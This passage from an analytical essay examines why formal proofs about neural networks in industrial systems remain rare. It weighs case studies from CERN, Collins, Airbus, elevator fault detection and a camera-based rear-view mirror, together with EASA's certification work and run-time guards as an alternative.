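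The researchers used their own tool, pyNeVer, to check local robustness for changes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with all measurements scaled to between 0 and 1. Each check took 8 to 27 seconds. The tool certified all three fault classifiers for changes of 0.001, two of them for 0.01, and none for 0.1. It certified none of the networks that estimate the deviation.

Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the networks estimating the deviation are less robust. But they ran pyNeVer in a mode that over-approximates the network's outputs, so the failed proofs may only mean that the approximation was too loose. A complete verifier could probably have determined quickly whether the properties hold for networks this small.

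The requirement was also demanding, because it allowed the output to change by at most twice the largest change in any input. For tiny changes, this means the output's sensitivities to the 187 measurements can add up to no more than 2, or about 0.011 each on average, which a useful estimator could easily exceed.

### A rear-view mirror that nobody tried to verify

AIDOaRt was a European research project on using AI to develop cyber-physical systems. One of its industrial partners, the Italian company Abinsula, proposed an electronic rear-view mirror. Four cameras would film the surroundings at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and up to 60 frames per second, and neural networks would detect objects and alert the driver.

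Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, considered the popular object detector YOLO close to ideal for this task. Its latest version had 109 convolutional layers, while the benchmarks in the 2021 VNN-COMP had 11. They concluded that the available verifiers were far from able to handle YOLO. They planned to look into shrinking the network, verifying only part of it or improving the tools.

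Verifiers have since improved, but not enough to change this conclusion. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 competition included image classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers. Its simplified YOLO network takes 8,112 numbers as input, whereas a colour image from one of Abinsula's cameras contains over six million.

The number of layers is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, however, and Eramo and colleagues did not report running a verifier. They also did not write down a property for one to check. Even with a much faster verifier, they would still have had to decide what the mirror must detect, and in which images.

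### Do small networks with clear requirements get proofs?

The CERN network comes closest to a fair test of this. It was tiny, and the engineers could state its requirements. CERN also had the skills. It has more than 3,000 PLCs, and Fernández Adiego reports that engineers there have applied PLCverif to many critical programs. Even so, the work did not produce a verified controller, mainly because the network violated some of its requirements, which a better algorithm would only have revealed sooner.

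None of the five explanations fully accounts for this result. Ordinary training rewards a network for imitating its data but does not force it to respect a fan-speed limit. The Airbus networks had the same weakness. Engineers can change the training, as Airbus was doing, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that there is no clear way to repair a network once a verifier has found a fault. A company therefore has to want a proof enough to pay for repairs as well.

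Incentives are another possible explanation. Fernández Adiego advises using formal methods when a failure would cost more than the verification, and lists time, limits on computation and poor usability as reasons why engineers seldom use them. The cases show that algorithms and requirements do not fully explain the lag in verifying small networks. They are much weaker evidence that incentives explain the rest, because CERN made the effort and still had no proof for most of what it wanted to verify.

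One controller is also a very small sample, and it comes from a research laboratory. A company that tried a verifier, could not get it to run and went back to testing would have little reason to publish. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention their failed attempt with alpha-beta-CROWN in a single sentence, and might not have mentioned it if the other tools had also failed. Manufacturers may also have successful proofs in confidential safety files.

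A better test would follow several dozen small industrial controllers from design to operation and record whether anyone attempted a proof. If most teams never tried, the most likely cause would be incentives or skills. If most tried and found counterexamples, researchers should concentrate on how they train the networks.

### Size, feedback or the property?

The next table compares what held back verification in each case.

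| Case | Was size the obstacle? | Did anyone analyse feedback? | Problems with the requirement or the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN cooling tower | Only for general-purpose tools | No | The network broke two requirements, and some assertions were inconsistent |
| Collins remaining life | No | Not applicable | 17 of 62 properties were false |
| Airbus stress | No | Not applicable | Nearly 45% of cases failed, perhaps partly because of the requirement |
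| Elevator faults | Unclear, because the tool approximated | Not applicable | The requirement may have been too strict |
| Abinsula mirror | Probably | No | Nobody stated a formal property |

Only the mirror case clearly fits the scaling argument, and it is also the only one with a large vision network. In the other four, the tools finished, and the property often turned out to be false or badly chosen. This favours a broad version of the specification argument, in which engineers can write a requirement but struggle to write one that a good network should meet.

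But a paper is much easier to write about a network that a tool can handle, so the sample probably understates how often size stops a project. Two of the five cases also come from the same group at the University of Sassari. A record of every network that companies considered verifying, including those they rejected as too large, would be more representative.

These cases provide almost no evidence about feedback. The remaining-life, stress and elevator networks do not control anything, and CERN left the closed loop for future work. The omission matters because none of CERN's six requirements covers the temperature of the outgoing water, which the controller is supposed to regulate, so the network could meet all six and still let the water get too warm.

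Running closed-loop verification tools on the tower controller would test the feedback explanation. CERN already has equations for the towers from its model predictive controller, and such tools have verified controllers several times larger than this one. The tower's three modes would complicate the analysis because each has different equations. If the computed temperatures exceeded the limits while simulated ones stayed well inside them, feedback would be the obstacle. If the tools succeeded, the proof would have been missing only because nobody had tried.

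### Has a certifier accepted a proof?

The closest case is ForMuLA, a joint study that Collins and the European aviation regulator, EASA, published in April 2023. They used a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings to examine where formal methods could help with certification. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that such methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's key certification objectives. By design, it does not recommend any particular method or tool.

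This is acceptance in principle, which the process industry lacks. Fernández Adiego points out that IEC 61511 refers to model checking several times. A process engineer can therefore cite the standard to support model-checking an ordinary program, but not a network that replaces it.

But no product was approved under ForMuLA. Cofer's (2023) slides on the project describe formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance". They also list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals, so the company had an interest in a favourable result.

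EASA's interim report on a later research project, MLEAP, cites ForMuLA's finding that formal methods are an efficient way to meet some of the agency's objectives. MLEAP's test cases included collision avoidance for drones and camera-based maintenance inspection. EASA says it used the project's first findings in its guidance on machine learning and will use the final report to support its rulemaking.

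Collins has also worked on proofs about accuracy on new data, which developers usually assess statistically. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method that aims to bound the error on such data with mathematical certainty. A certifier would probably find such a bound more useful than a proof of robustness around selected points.

The aviation evidence suggests that regulators can take an interest in proofs before the rules are complete. The evidence also fits the incentive explanation fairly well, since Collins invested in formal methods in an industry where they may one day count towards approval. But an avionics supplier also has more expertise and stricter safety targets than most chemical companies, so the rules may not be the main difference. The decisive evidence would be an approved aircraft system whose maker had used a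 proof about a network in place of some tests. If several makers then did the same, while similar networks in the process industry still had no proofs, that would strongly support the incentive explanation.

### Would a guard have done the same job?

For the fault in CERN's fan speed, a guard would have been easier than a proof. If v is the speed the network requests in ventilation mode, in percent, the PLC could use

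min(max(v, 60), 100)

instead. This keeps the speed within its limits whatever the network does, and it keeps working after retraining. A conventional controller could also take over if the water approached its temperature limit, though CERN would have to show that the switch happened early enough. Fernández Adiego includes run-time verification in CERN's plans, alongside verification of the network's design and code.

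The elevator and the mirror also have backups if the network makes an error. Elevators have mechanical brakes that do not depend on a fault classifier, and a driver can still look at the mirror's picture if the software misses a car. In both cases, an error could still make an accident more likely.

Guards are less suitable for the aircraft maintenance networks. Nobody can measure the remaining life of a bearing while it is still working, so a monitor cannot immediately detect an estimate that is 500 hours too long. An airline could set a maximum time between inspections, but it would then lose some of the savings that justified the network. Airbus has a better option: it can run the full simulation on a sample of flights and compare the stresses. This would reveal common errors but could miss one that affected only a few unusual flights.

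The opposing view is therefore strongest for the one controller among the five cases and weakest for networks whose errors can stay hidden for months. This judgement rests on how the systems work, because the published studies did not compare proofs with guards. Engineers could run a verified network and an unverified one behind identical guards, in simulation and then on a real plant, and count how often the guards intervened and how many harmful errors got past them. If the verified network did no better, the proof would have added little to safety.
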